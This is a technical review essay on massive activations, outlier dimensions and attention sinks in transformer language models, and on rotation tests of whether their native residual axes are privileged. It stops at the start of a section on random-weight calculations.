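Kovaleva and colleagues found in 2021 that zeroing a few outlier dimensions disrupted BERT, an early language model. In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues found that storing the outlier dimensions of larger models at low precision ruined their performance. Mingjie Sun and colleagues described a more extreme case in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median in its layer.

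An outlier dimension is large at most tokens. A massive activation is far larger but occurs at only a few tokens, usually including the first. One coordinate can show both patterns. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, compared four released models:

| Model | Massive activations | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Coordinates 1423 and 1806, above 1,000 at the first token | Coordinate 1423 |
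| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | None; the largest value is 38.5 | Coordinate 1572 |
| GPT-OSS | None | Yes |

The last two models use modified attention mechanisms. Qwen3-Next multiplies the attention output by learned gates, and GPT-OSS gives heads a learned alternative to attending to real tokens. Both lack massive activations but still have outlier dimensions.

These models differ in many other ways, but a controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. When Kaul and colleagues gave a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 their modified softmax, which lets attention heads give every token almost no weight, the largest value at the first token fell from 7,018 to 1,134 (averaged over layers). At the other tokens, it fell only from 1,015 to 967. An explanation of massive activations therefore doesn't necessarily explain outlier dimensions.

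### How massive activations form

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through seven Llama and Qwen models. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and MLP blocks separately. Block 4 writes the massive activations into the residual stream, and block 62 cancels them by writing nearly opposite values. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 writes them and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them. The blocks in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates, so the massive activations persist through most of the network.

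The block that writes them is an MLP with SwiGLU. For the affected tokens, the nonlinearity passes its input on almost unchanged, so the output, a product of two nearly linear factors, is approximately quadratic. In an affected coordinate k, it is about

cₖ(s·h)²,

where h is the normalized input, s is a fixed direction and cₖ is a large constant. If two coordinates have constants of 50 and 25, a token with s·h = 6 gets values of 1,800 and 900, while a token with s·h = 0.2 gets only 2 and 1. Since the affected coordinates share nearly the same s, they become large together and in nearly fixed ratios. Only a few coordinates are affected because the output matrix has unusually large entries in only a few rows, and each row writes to one residual coordinate.

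The trigger for massive activations may also lie on a native axis. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single coordinate of the MLP's input, at a fixed position in each model, controls whether massive activations appear. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to the normalization and MLP weights of one layer.

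The first token triggers this mechanism because it can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. This map turns its vector toward s. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary items produced massive activations when Sun and colleagues placed them first. Periods and newlines can also produce massive activations later in the text, because in many early heads these tokens attend mostly to themselves.

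SwiGLU makes massive activations larger, but they can form without it. In 7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, the largest activation was 3,818 with SwiGLU, 688 with a purely linear layer in place of each MLP, and 637 with attention blocks only.

### Removing them after training and during training

Mingjie Sun and colleagues found in 2024 that setting just the few largest massive activations to zero makes a trained model collapse. The model depends on these values because its later blocks have adapted to them, but a model trained without them might do equally well. One example is the model Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens, which has almost no outliers.

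The effect of suppressing outliers also depends on how it is done. Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models while capping every residual activation at a fixed size. Training diverged with a cap of 100 or lower, and a cap of 1,000 slightly raised the final loss. When they added gates to the attention output, the model trained even with a cap of 10, and its loss rose by 0.003. Most of the instability therefore came from disrupting attention, which the gates compensated for.

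### Emergence during training

Adam and the usual random initializations treat all residual coordinates alike, so the coordinates that become outliers should differ between seeds. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, confirmed this with Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. The three largest coordinates at the token with the massive activations were 357, 130 and 966 in one run of Pythia-410m, 110, 345 and 27 in a second, and 424, 584 and 216 in a third. These sets share no coordinates, as expected by chance, since two random sets of three from 1,024 coordinates would overlap less than 1 percent of the time. Two runs of a 51-million-parameter model shared coordinate 399, which would happen by chance in about 2 percent of pairs.

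The coordinates that end up largest emerge early in a run. In Pythia-410m, the three largest coordinates at the end of training were already the three largest at about step 4,000 of 143,000. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest coordinate was first 221, then 308, then 207 from about step 5,000 onward. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change in models trained with 4-bit arithmetic, where large values inside the blocks moved between coordinates for several thousand steps before settling.

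Experiments in the life-cycle paper show that Adam sustains the growth of outlier dimensions and weight decay limits it, although the paper's subtitle calls the growth "weight-decay-driven". The weights that write to a residual coordinate form one row of each output matrix. The loss gradient can make a row grow, while weight decay shrinks it in proportion to its size. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradient's push toward growth, relative to the size of the weights, was about 0.0001, well below the decay coefficient of 0.01. When McClendon and colleagues rescaled the gradients as Adam does, the push exceeded the decay for the large coordinates but stayed near zero for random ones.

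For example, suppose a weight of 0.5 has a steady gradient of −0.0001 and a decay term of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. With the raw gradient, the weight shrinks because the decay term is larger. Adam rescales the gradient to a magnitude of 1, so the weight grows, although noise makes the rescaled gradient smaller in practice. A single scale shared by all weights might also have made the gradient larger than the decay term. The measurement therefore shows that Adam's rescaling sustains the outliers, but not that the rescaling must be separate for each weight.

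To test the effect of weight decay, McClendon and colleagues continued training the 51-million-parameter model from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without decay. At a constant learning rate, the median activation size fell by 11 percent with decay and kept rising without it. The massive activation was noisier, and with decay it levelled off instead of falling. In runs with different decay coefficients, its peak was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient roughly halved the peak. At the usual setting, the weights that write to the massive activation kept growing while it shrank, so its later decline has another cause, which they did not identify. In the larger, 7-billion-parameter models of Sun and colleagues, turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275.

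Later in training, the outliers become concentrated in fewer coordinates. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000 of Pythia-410m, the top three coordinates' share of the token's squared length rose from 55 to 99 percent, as coordinates in the middle ranks shrank one after another. The coordinates that grew gained 2.9 times as much as the others lost, so the total also grew. It is unclear why some coordinates stay large while others collapse, since Adam had earlier given both a similar push.

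The large coordinates also partly substitute for one another. At step 16,000, removing any one of the top three lowered the average attention to the first token by 0.004 to 0.015, while removing all three together lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

Activations and weights can change differently during training. *When Flat Minima Fail* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that the excess kurtosis of Pythia-160m's weights rose from 1.2 to 27.9 by about step 87,000 and then fell to 3.3. Weight kurtosis therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether activation outliers persist.

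### Attention sinks

One explanation of massive activations starts from the softmax in attention, which makes each token's attention weights add up to one. A head must therefore assign its attention somewhere, even when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient target because every later token can attend to it. A token that absorbs unused attention in this way is called an attention sink.

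Massive activations make a token easy for attention heads to identify as a sink. When a few coordinates dominate a vector, RMSNorm shrinks all the others, so tokens with very different content end up with nearly the same normalized vector. Their keys are then nearly identical too, so a head can learn queries that match these keys in any text.

If this were the whole explanation, massive activations and attention sinks would always occur together. Sun and colleagues tested whether they do by changing one part of their 7-billion-parameter model at a time. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

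| Change | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Separate tanh for each coordinate instead of normalization | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention head | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

Two of the changes greatly reduced the activations but left the sinks in place. Excluding early positions from the loss made the largest activation ten times larger but sinks much rarer. Gates suppressed both, which supports the idea that unused attention contributes to massive activations in standard models, although sinks and very large activations can each occur without the other.

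Chen, Lin and Yao proposed another explanation in 2026, that massive activations serve to limit the gradients reaching the first token. In training, this token collects gradients from all the later tokens that attend to it. Normalization divides the gradient by the root mean square of the token's vector, so a longer vector receives a smaller gradient. McClendon and colleagues checked this relation by removing large coordinates one at a time. The product of gradient size and root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 whichever coordinate they removed, so the gradient depends on the length of the whole vector, and the largest coordinate has no special role.

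In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) argues that models need massive activations for some function. Vemula split the residual stream into one stream for intermediate work and a second that blocks could add to but not overwrite. The model predicted from the second stream alone. At 290 million parameters, this stream also developed an outlier, which was 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average.

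This is weak evidence that the model needs an outlier, because the second stream may have inherited its outlier from the first. The second stream copies from the first through a learned map that starts as the identity, and both streams had their outlier on the same coordinate. A control model that normalized its queries and keys reached about the same loss, and its main outlier was smaller at the first token than elsewhere.

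Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that massive activations also make a model's output less sensitive to small changes in the input, by moving its internal vectors away from the boundaries where its nonlinearities change behaviour. In language-model pretraining, the growth of massive activations closely tracked accuracy under adversarial changes to the token embeddings. Many other properties of the model also change during training, so this correlation does not show that massive activations cause the robustness.

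### Outlier-driven rescaling

Qiu and colleagues attribute outlier dimensions to normalization. Under RMSNorm, enlarging one coordinate shrinks all the others, so an outlier can control the size of the rest of the vector. Unused attention can't easily explain these dimensions, because they are large at most tokens and persist in models without attention sinks.

A vector with 2,047 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 45 has a root mean square of about 1.41, so normalization reduces the ordinary coordinates to 0.71 and the outlier to about 32. A learned gain of 0.004 can then reduce the outlier to 0.13, so that it rescales the other coordinates while contributing almost nothing itself. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model, Qiu and colleagues found that the gain on the outlier dimension, coordinate 304, fell as low as 0.004, while most other gains were close to 1.

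If outliers serve to rescale the vector, giving the model another way to rescale it should make the outliers smaller. In January 2026, Qiu and colleagues tested this without replacing Adam. Their GatedNorm multiplies each normalized coordinate by a learned number between 0 and 1 that depends on the whole normalized vector. In a 2-billion-parameter model, gated attention alone reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 2,800, and adding GatedNorm reduced it to 430. The loss fell from 1.964 to 1.957 with gated attention alone and to 1.951 with both.

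They also tried keeping the mechanism but moving the large values into the weights. A learned scaling vector applied just before RMSNorm can enlarge one coordinate, so the residual stream doesn't need to carry a large value. This reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 640 in the 2-billion-parameter model and from 1,960 to 988 in the 24.6-billion-parameter model.

GatedNorm worked better in the larger model. It kept activations low throughout training on 500 billion tokens and raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8. With weights and activations stored in 4 bits, it raised the average from 50.9 to 53.4. These results show that Adam doesn't inevitably produce very large outliers. But GatedNorm shrank the outliers without eliminating them, and Qiu and colleagues didn't measure how strongly the remaining structure follows the native axes.

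Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, also kept a version of Adam. They removed the normalization before each block, normalized the block outputs instead, and regularized queries and keys. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this lowered some activations' kurtosis by orders of magnitude, with about the same loss as a standard model. (Their kurtosis doesn't subtract the mean, so its values aren't directly comparable with the others in this section.)

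It is less clear that models need this rescaling. When Qiu and colleagues replaced normalization with a separate tanh for each coordinate, which prevents one coordinate from rescaling the others, training diverged at the usual learning rate. At a lower rate it converged, but to a loss of 2.22 instead of 1.96. The same replacement did not make Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model worse. They used a learning rate less than a tenth of Qiu and colleagues' usual rate, so rescaling may matter mainly when training takes large steps.

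### Token frequency

Puccetti and colleagues argued in 2022 that the frequency of tokens in the training data drives outlier dimensions in BERT-like models. But frequency explains little about the massive activations that newer models produce at the first token. In the vocabulary test by Sun and colleagues, at least 98 percent of tokens, whether common or rare, produced massive activations when placed first. The exceptions were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed from their random starting values, so frequency matters only because a token needs some training to produce these activations.

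The vocabulary test doesn't rule out that token frequency helps create a shared direction at later tokens. But token frequency can't determine which coordinate carries the outlier, because relabelling the coordinates doesn't change how often a token occurs. The Pythia runs also used the same kind of data, yet their outliers appeared in different coordinates.

### Why the large direction lies on a native axis

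The functional explanations give reasons for a vector to be long or to have a large component in some fixed direction, but most don't require that direction to be a native axis. A long vector reduces gradients equally well whichever way it points, and a head can detect a sink by any fixed direction. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that, in idealized residual networks, the function alone can't single out any native coordinate.

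An experiment by Qiu and colleagues supports this separation. Besides GatedNorm, which gates each coordinate separately, they tried a gate that multiplies the whole normalized vector by one number, which doesn't depend on the axes. It reduced outlier dimensions about as much as GatedNorm, although it improved the loss less. The outliers seem to serve to control the vector's overall size, which could be done in any coordinates.

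Adam could then explain the alignment. A functional need would create a large direction, and Adam would turn it toward a native axis by scaling each weight separately. Two results fit this explanation. In the rotation experiments of Elhage and colleagues, the outliers followed the coordinates in which the weights were stored. Kaul and colleagues found that a model trained using SGD with momentum, for eight times as long as one trained with Adam, predicted text slightly better but had a kurtosis of 5, compared with 140 for the Adam model. Weaker training therefore can't explain why SGD produces so few outliers.

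The most direct test is OrthoAdam, which computes Adam's steps in rotated coordinates. If Adam alone determined the alignment, OrthoAdam should bring the kurtosis close to 3 even in a model that still needs a large direction. Kaul and colleagues applied it with and without their modified softmax in two models of about 130 million parameters:

| Model | Change | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
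|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| GPT-2 | Modified softmax | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| GPT-2 | OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| GPT-2 | Both | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2 | None | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Llama 2 | Modified softmax | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| Llama 2 | OrthoAdam | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Llama 2 | Both | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2, the later tokens behave roughly as this interpretation predicts, but the first token doesn't. In the Llama 2 model, OrthoAdam had no effect by itself. Either its rotations left some of Adam's dependence on the native axes in place, or something else can align outliers with those axes when attention heads must attend to some token. The cause is unclear, but it isn't separate normalization gains, because these models used one shared gain.

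In other models, separate gains do contribute. With both OrthoAdam and the modified softmax, a GPT-2 model had a kurtosis of 3.0 with one shared gain and 381 with a separate gain for each coordinate. Outlier-driven rescaling may explain why. A single small gain can suppress an outlier, but only if the outlier lies on a native axis. For an outlier in any other direction, training would have to adjust every matrix that multiplies the vector to cancel the outlier. With separate gains, the functional need for outliers can therefore itself favour placing them on the native axes.

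The sizes of the activations roughly indicate whether the large vectors disappeared or only changed direction. Spreading one large value over about 1,000 coordinates leaves roughly 1/32 of it in a typical coordinate, and the largest of 1,000 Gaussian entries is a little over three times the typical size, so spreading alone would reduce the largest value about ninefold. In the three smaller GPT-2 models, both changes together reduced it 3- to 11-fold at later tokens and 20- to 104-fold at the first token. The first token's vector must therefore have become much shorter, while the later vectors may have stayed long and only lost their alignment. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the reduction at later tokens was 53-fold, so those vectors became shorter too.

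The trillion-token model of Park and colleagues still had attention sinks, although its excess kurtosis stayed low. Its sink tokens could have long vectors that point away from the native axes, or its heads could identify sink tokens that don't have long vectors. Kurtosis can't show which is true, because even a very long vector has an excess kurtosis of about 0 if it is spread over all coordinates. Comparing the lengths and directions of the sink tokens' vectors with those of other tokens would distinguish the two possibilities.

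## Comparing a trained network's own axes with rotated ones

Kurtosis detects native axes that carry unusually large values. An axis can also be special because its pattern of responses recurs in separately trained models, or because it tracks something people have a name for, such as how pleasant a word is. Rotation tests look for such axes by comparing a model's activations with a fixed target, one axis at a time, and checking whether the matches get worse after a random rotation.

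### How a rotation test works

Suppose model X stores two uncorrelated features of equal variance on its axes as (a, b), and model Y stores them as (b, a). For each axis of Y, the test finds the axis of X that correlates with it most strongly, ignoring the sign. Both correlations are 1. If X's activations are rotated by 45 degrees, its axes hold (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 instead, and both correlations drop to 0.71. The rotation preserves all distances between activation vectors, so the drop comes only from the choice of axes.

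If Y stored (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 instead, X's native axes would score 0.71, and rotating X by 45 degrees would raise the score to 1. A complete test therefore compares the native axes' score with the average score over random rotations and the score of the best rotation an optimizer can find. The native axes score no better than random rotations if they are arbitrary, and as well as the best rotation if they match perfectly.

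With 1,000 uncorrelated features of equal variance, the best of 1,000 randomly rotated axes would correlate only about 0.11 with any one feature. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, and every rotated axis captures some of that variation. Rotated axes can therefore have correlations well above 0.11, which limits how much higher the native axes' correlations can be.

### Vision networks and sensory cortex

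Bau and colleagues used this kind of test on image classifiers in *Network Dissection* (2017). They matched individual units to labelled visual concepts such as objects, parts and textures, and found that rotated axes matched fewer concepts than native ones. This is consistent with the architecture, whose elementwise activation functions distinguish the units' axes from other directions.

A network can depend on its native axes without sharing them with other networks. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) began by testing this dependence in a small convolutional classifier with 92 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They rotated the values entering one layer's activation function, froze that layer and retrained the layers after it, then repeated the process layer by layer. Retraining couldn't compensate for the rotations, and performance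 fell about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random weights.

Brown and colleagues then compared separate runs by finding the reordering of units that made their activations most similar. Making the network up to 32 times wider hardly improved the match. At all but the smallest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones, so a good match between units is not by itself evidence that training found the same axes twice. Runs that shared two frozen early blocks matched much better in later layers, which suggests that early layers influence which axes later layers use.

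Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025; journal version 2026), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, compared native axes with rotated ones in several brain systems and in deep networks trained on natural images or sounds. They found that the native axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. This is compatible with the finding that separate runs match poorly, since units can match better than rotated axes do and still be far from identical.

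### Twelve language models

The residual stream is a harder case, because no activation function acts on its coordinates. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) applied Khosla and colleagues' method to the residual streams of 12 models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Nine are transformers and three are Mamba models, which process text without attention.

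They ran 627 sentences through each model and averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens. They left out the first token, and the last if it was punctuation or a special token, because extremely large activations at those positions inflated the results. For comparisons between models, they chose the best-matching axes on 60 percent of the sentences and measured the correlations on a separate 20 percent.

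With Pythia-160m as the reference, native axes had an average correlation of 0.27 with their best matches in other models, compared with 0.25 for randomly rotated axes. The difference was 0.021, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.027, and it was positive in all 12 comparisons. A second Pythia-160m, trained from another seed, matched the reference best, at 0.30. Sharing an architecture made the representations more alike, but the gap between native and rotated axes was about the same as for the other models.

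De Varda and colleagues also compared the models with brain scans of people reading the same sentences. For each small volume of brain tissue in the language areas, they found the single model axis that best predicted its response. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, and lowered it for every model in both. The correlations are small partly because the scans are noisy. Even in the most reliable volumes, responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only 0.09 to 0.13.

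The remaining targets were linguistic features that people can name:

| Feature | Native score minus rotated score | Models with a native advantage | Score of the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an invented word has a well-formed ending | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Whether a noun belongs to a stated category | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
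| How strongly a word evokes each of six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| How pleasant, arousing and controllable a word's referent is | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

The linear predictors that de Varda and colleagues fitted for these features were also sparser on the native axes, where a few units had more of the total weight than any few rotated axes did. The model's later blocks may not read the features the way these predictors do.

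Outlier dimensions might explain part of the advantage. Suppose 1,023 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and one has 30. After a random rotation, the outlier supplies 47 percent of the variance along a typical axis, so the rotated axes resemble one another and offer fewer distinct patterns to match. If this explains the advantage, the native axes are still special, but because their variances are unequal rather than because each one has a counterpart elsewhere. Standardizing each coordinate before the rotation would prevent the effect, but standardizing afterward would not. Leaving out the first token would not prevent it either, because that removes massive activations but not outlier dimensions.

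### How much better the best rotation does

The best rotation scored higher than the native axes in every model and for every target, with the smallest gap for the brain scans. Across all language-responsive brain volumes in one experiment, random rotations scored 0.037, the native axes 0.044 and the best rotation 0.057. De Varda and colleagues call the native axes "partially canonical" because they fall between random rotations and the best rotation. They note that in vision and hearing networks, and in sensory cortex, the native axes come much closer to the best rotation.

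The gap for linguistic features is large because the features amount to only 23 separate quantities, while every model has at least 768 axes. A rotation can therefore point one axis at each quantity and do anything with the rest. This is probably why a single rotation fitted to all the features did about as well as a separate rotation for each. The best-rotation scores show that the models encode these features along directions that are not native axes, but they don't show that every axis would have a meaning in some other coordinate system.

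### The native advantage during training

De Varda and colleagues tracked the advantage across 29 training checkpoints of Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they compared two runs of the same size that differed in random seed and data order.

Before training, the native axes scored on average 0.003 higher than rotated ones (95 percent interval −0.001 to 0.007), which is not a significant difference, as expected from the symmetry of Gaussian starting weights. By step 143,000 the advantage had grown to 0.014 (95 percent interval 0.010 to 0.018), and it was larger than at the start in all five model sizes. Most of the increase came after about step 30,000.

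In the four larger sizes, the match scores of native, rotated and optimally rotated axes all peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, then fell and partly recovered, while the native axes' advantage slowly grew. In the two largest, a similarity measure unaffected by rotations rose throughout training, so the runs' representations kept becoming more alike even while individual axes matched less well.

The late growth also came after the massive activations in Pythia-410m, whose largest coordinates were in place by about step 4,000. So the advantage doesn't simply reflect when a model settles on its outlier coordinates, although those coordinates kept growing relative to the others long afterward.

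### Rotations between separately trained Pythia models

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result, that separately trained transformers store the same information in coordinates related by a uniformly random rotation. The evidence comes from nine runs of Pythia-70m and small two-layer transformers trained to track nested brackets.

For each pair of runs, McCann recorded both models' activations on the same text and computed the orthogonal matrix R that brings one set closest to the other. This calculation, called orthogonal Procrustes, needs only one batch of activations. R can rotate the axes, reorder them or flip their signs.

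As a practical test, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one run and applied it to the others. An SAE learns to reconstruct an activation vector as a sum of a few feature directions, each scaled by how active that feature is. The share of variance McCann's SAE reconstructed on the other runs was negative at all internal layers from layer 2 onward, meaning it did worse than always predicting the average activation. After multiplication by R, the same SAE reconstructed 85 to 99 percent of the variance.

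This shows that an SAE trained on one run can't be used on another without first aligning the two runs' coordinates. It doesn't show whether the native axes are arbitrary, because the SAE would also fail if both runs used the same axes in a different order. For example, coordinate 7 of one run might correspond to coordinate 212 of the other, and R would still correct the mismatch. To tell whether the axes are arbitrary, McCann needs evidence about R itself.

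### What the distance from the identity shows

In the Pythia runs, R was an average distance of 31.99 from the identity matrix, which leaves every axis in place. A uniformly random rotation in d dimensions is about √(2d) from it, or 32 for d = 512. McCann takes this agreement within 0.1 percent as evidence that R is random.

But the distance depends only on the sum of R's diagonal entries, written tr(R), because

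‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2·tr(R).

If the diagonal entries of R add up to nearly zero, the distance is therefore about √(2d). A random reordering of 512 axes leaves one axis in place on average, so tr(R) is about 1 and the distance is about √1,022, or 31.97.

The distance should be close to 32 for any two independent runs of Pythia-70m, however well their axes match. Relabelling one run's residual coordinates gives an equally likely run. For any R, tr(R) averages between −1 and 1 over all such relabellings, with a standard deviation of at most about 1, so the distance is almost always within about 0.1 of 32.

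The small bracket models fit the prediction less well. In 64 dimensions, random rotations have a distance of 11.31 ± 0.09, but the runs with independent starting weights had distances from 10.80 to 11.25. The lowest values are too small for a uniformly random rotation. All these models add the same fixed position encoding to their inputs, which probably causes some of their axes to partly align across runs.

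The distance is more informative within a single run, where the coordinates keep the same numbering. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70m run, R's distance from the identity at layer 3 was 16.81, so the formula gives tr(R) of about 371, or 0.72 per axis. Completely scrambled axes would average about 0, so many of the axes kept much of their early role. Even so, an SAE trained at one of these checkpoints failed at the other until McCann applied the rotation.

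### What the eigenvalues add

Many kinds of matrix share a distance of √(2d), so McCann also compared R's eigenvalues with those of random rotations. The eigenvalues of an orthogonal matrix lie on the unit circle in the complex plane, and those of a random rotation are spread almost evenly around it. McCann found no difference between the two sets of eigenvalues using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The p-values were about 1.000 for every pair of runs.

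This rules out some structured alternatives, such as R rotating only half the dimensions, which would make half its eigenvalues equal 1. But the test can't easily distinguish a random rotation from a random reordering of the axes. A reordering moves axes in cycles, and each cycle of length n contributes n evenly spaced eigenvalues. A random reordering of 512 axes has about seven cycles on average, some of them very long, so its eigenvalues are also spread almost evenly. The main irregularity is that about seven of the 512, or 1.3 percent, equal exactly 1. For a single pair of runs, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects at the usual threshold only if the gap is at least about 6 percent.

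The consistently high p-values are also a reason to doubt the test. If its assumptions held and the two distributions were the same, the p-values would vary between 0 and 1. But the eigenvalues of an orthogonal matrix repel each other, so they are spread more evenly than the independent draws the test assumes, and the test rarely finds a difference.

Even with a more sensitive test, the eigenvalues can't show whether R lines up native axes, because they stay the same when both models' coordinates undergo the same rotation. For example, if the axes of two runs match perfectly after reordering, rotating both runs' coordinates by the same random matrix breaks the one-to-one match but leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

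### A comparison that does depend on the axes

McCann reports one measurement that is sensitive to matching axes, the distance between R and the nearest reordering. This distance would be 0 if the two runs had the same axes in a different order. It was 29.6, which rules out anything close to a complete match. By the same formula as before, the matched entries of R average 0.14, compared with 1 for perfect matches.

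McCann attributes the drop from 32 to 29.6 entirely to chance, since a search over all reorderings will find some that fit a random matrix slightly better than others. A rough calculation suggests that chance may not explain all of it. The entries of a random rotation in 512 dimensions are typically about 0.044 in size, and the largest of the 512 entries in a row averages about 0.134. Matching the largest entry in every row would reduce the distance only to about 29.8. Allowing sign flips lowers this limit to about 29.6, but an actual reordering can't reach it because some rows have their largest entry in the same column.

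The gap would amount to only a few well-matched axes, which could be outlier dimensions. Running the same search on simulated random rotations would show whether the gap is real.

| Measurement, for d = 512 | Random rotation | Random reordering | McCann's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the identity | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.99 |
| Eigenvalues | Spread almost evenly | Spread almost evenly, about 1.3 percent equal to 1 | No detectable difference from a random rotation |
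| Distance from the nearest reordering | At least 29.8, or 29.6 with sign flips | 0 | 29.6 |

### Whether the two findings conflict

Taken literally, the two claims conflict. If R were uniformly random regardless of the models' axes, native axes would match no better than rotated ones, but de Varda and colleagues, who tested Pythia-70m and other sizes in the same model family, find that native axes match slightly better. The measurements are still compatible, because McCann's tests used R's distance from the identity and its eigenvalues, which don't depend on how well the axes match, and so could not have detected an effect this small.

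The distance from the nearest reordering could reveal a few strong matches, but not weak ones, even if there were many. Suppose an advantage of 0.014 meant that the entry of R linking each axis to its true counterpart was 0.014 higher than chance. That increase is a third of the size of a typical random entry, so the search would still mostly pick other entries that happened to be large. The rotation test can detect an effect this small because it averages many small differences and measures its own baseline by rotating the same activations.

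Both studies also find that most of what separately trained models share does not lie along their native axes. A general rotation recovers nearly all of the reconstruction quality that McCann's SAEs lose. The low single-axis correlations suggest that only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs would recover little of it. Applying the SAEs after only those changes would test this directly.

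### How much the SAEs have in common

Good reconstruction after rotation doesn't prove that two runs have the same features. In the bracket models, McCann's SAE explained 98 to 99 percent of the variance of another run's rotated activations, but it also explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance of Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Most of the recovery could therefore come from matching covariances.

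A better check is whether the same SAE feature is active on the same tokens in both runs. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two runs rose from at most 0.08 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Between 15 and 51 percent of features had a correlation above 0.5, so rotation recovers a substantial share of the common features but far from all of them.

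Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. When each run had its own SAE, at least 99 percent of decoder directions at intermediate layers had, without any alignment, a close counterpart in another run's SAE, and the average cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. McCann concludes that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. But a decoder must produce activations in its own model's coordinates, so a random rotation should separate the decoders too. The closest of 4,096 random directions to a given direction would have a cosine of only about 0.16 with it. One possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights and many of their decoder directions barely moved.

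Steering vectors also transferred badly between runs. McCann computed three in one Pythia run, each the difference between the average activations for two kinds of sentence, such as positive and negative. Adding them unchanged to other runs disturbed the predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as adding them to the original run. Rotating the vectors first should help if the account is right, but McCann did not test this.

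### Cause and use

A rotation test shows that native axes differ from rotated ones, but not why. De Varda and colleagues consider Adam a possible cause, since under Adam a residual coordinate might receive most of its input from a few MLP units and so respond similarly to them. There is a theoretical reason to expect the MLP units themselves to recur across models. *Contravariance Theory* proves that if two minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task and their representations agree up to a linear map and a shift, their preferred axes must agree too.

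The study can't isolate Adam's contribution because it compares 12 finished models without varying how they were trained. Running the same test on pairs of models trained with SGD, or with Adam's steps computed in rotated coordinates, would isolate it. The invariance lemma predicts no native advantage under SGD if the normalization step has one shared gain. Similarly, observing axes in the brain that respond selectively to faces or food can't settle whether they reflect the biological importance of those things, so *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) looks for causes in artificial networks.

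The test doesn't show that a model uses its native axes either. The convolutional classifier did depend on its hidden layers' axes, but rotating a transformer's whole residual stream changes none of its predictions if the normalization's gains and mean subtraction are first folded into the weights. The rotated model would work exactly as well, but its native axes would lose their advantage in a rotation test.

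De Varda and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that sparse readouts from native axes keep different computations from interfering with each other. This could apply only to interference during learning, because the rotated model performs the same computations as the original when it processes text. Learning could depend on the residual axes because Adam's updates depend on the coordinates. To test this, one could train a model and its rotated copy further on the same new data and see whether the copy forgets more of what it had learned.

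## Calculations that assume random weights

Some methods calculate a network's behavior by treating its weights as random draws. This assumption is exactly true before training, when independence and symmetry make many terms in the calculation cancel. After training, the same terms can add up.

### Why a wide random layer is nearly Gaussian

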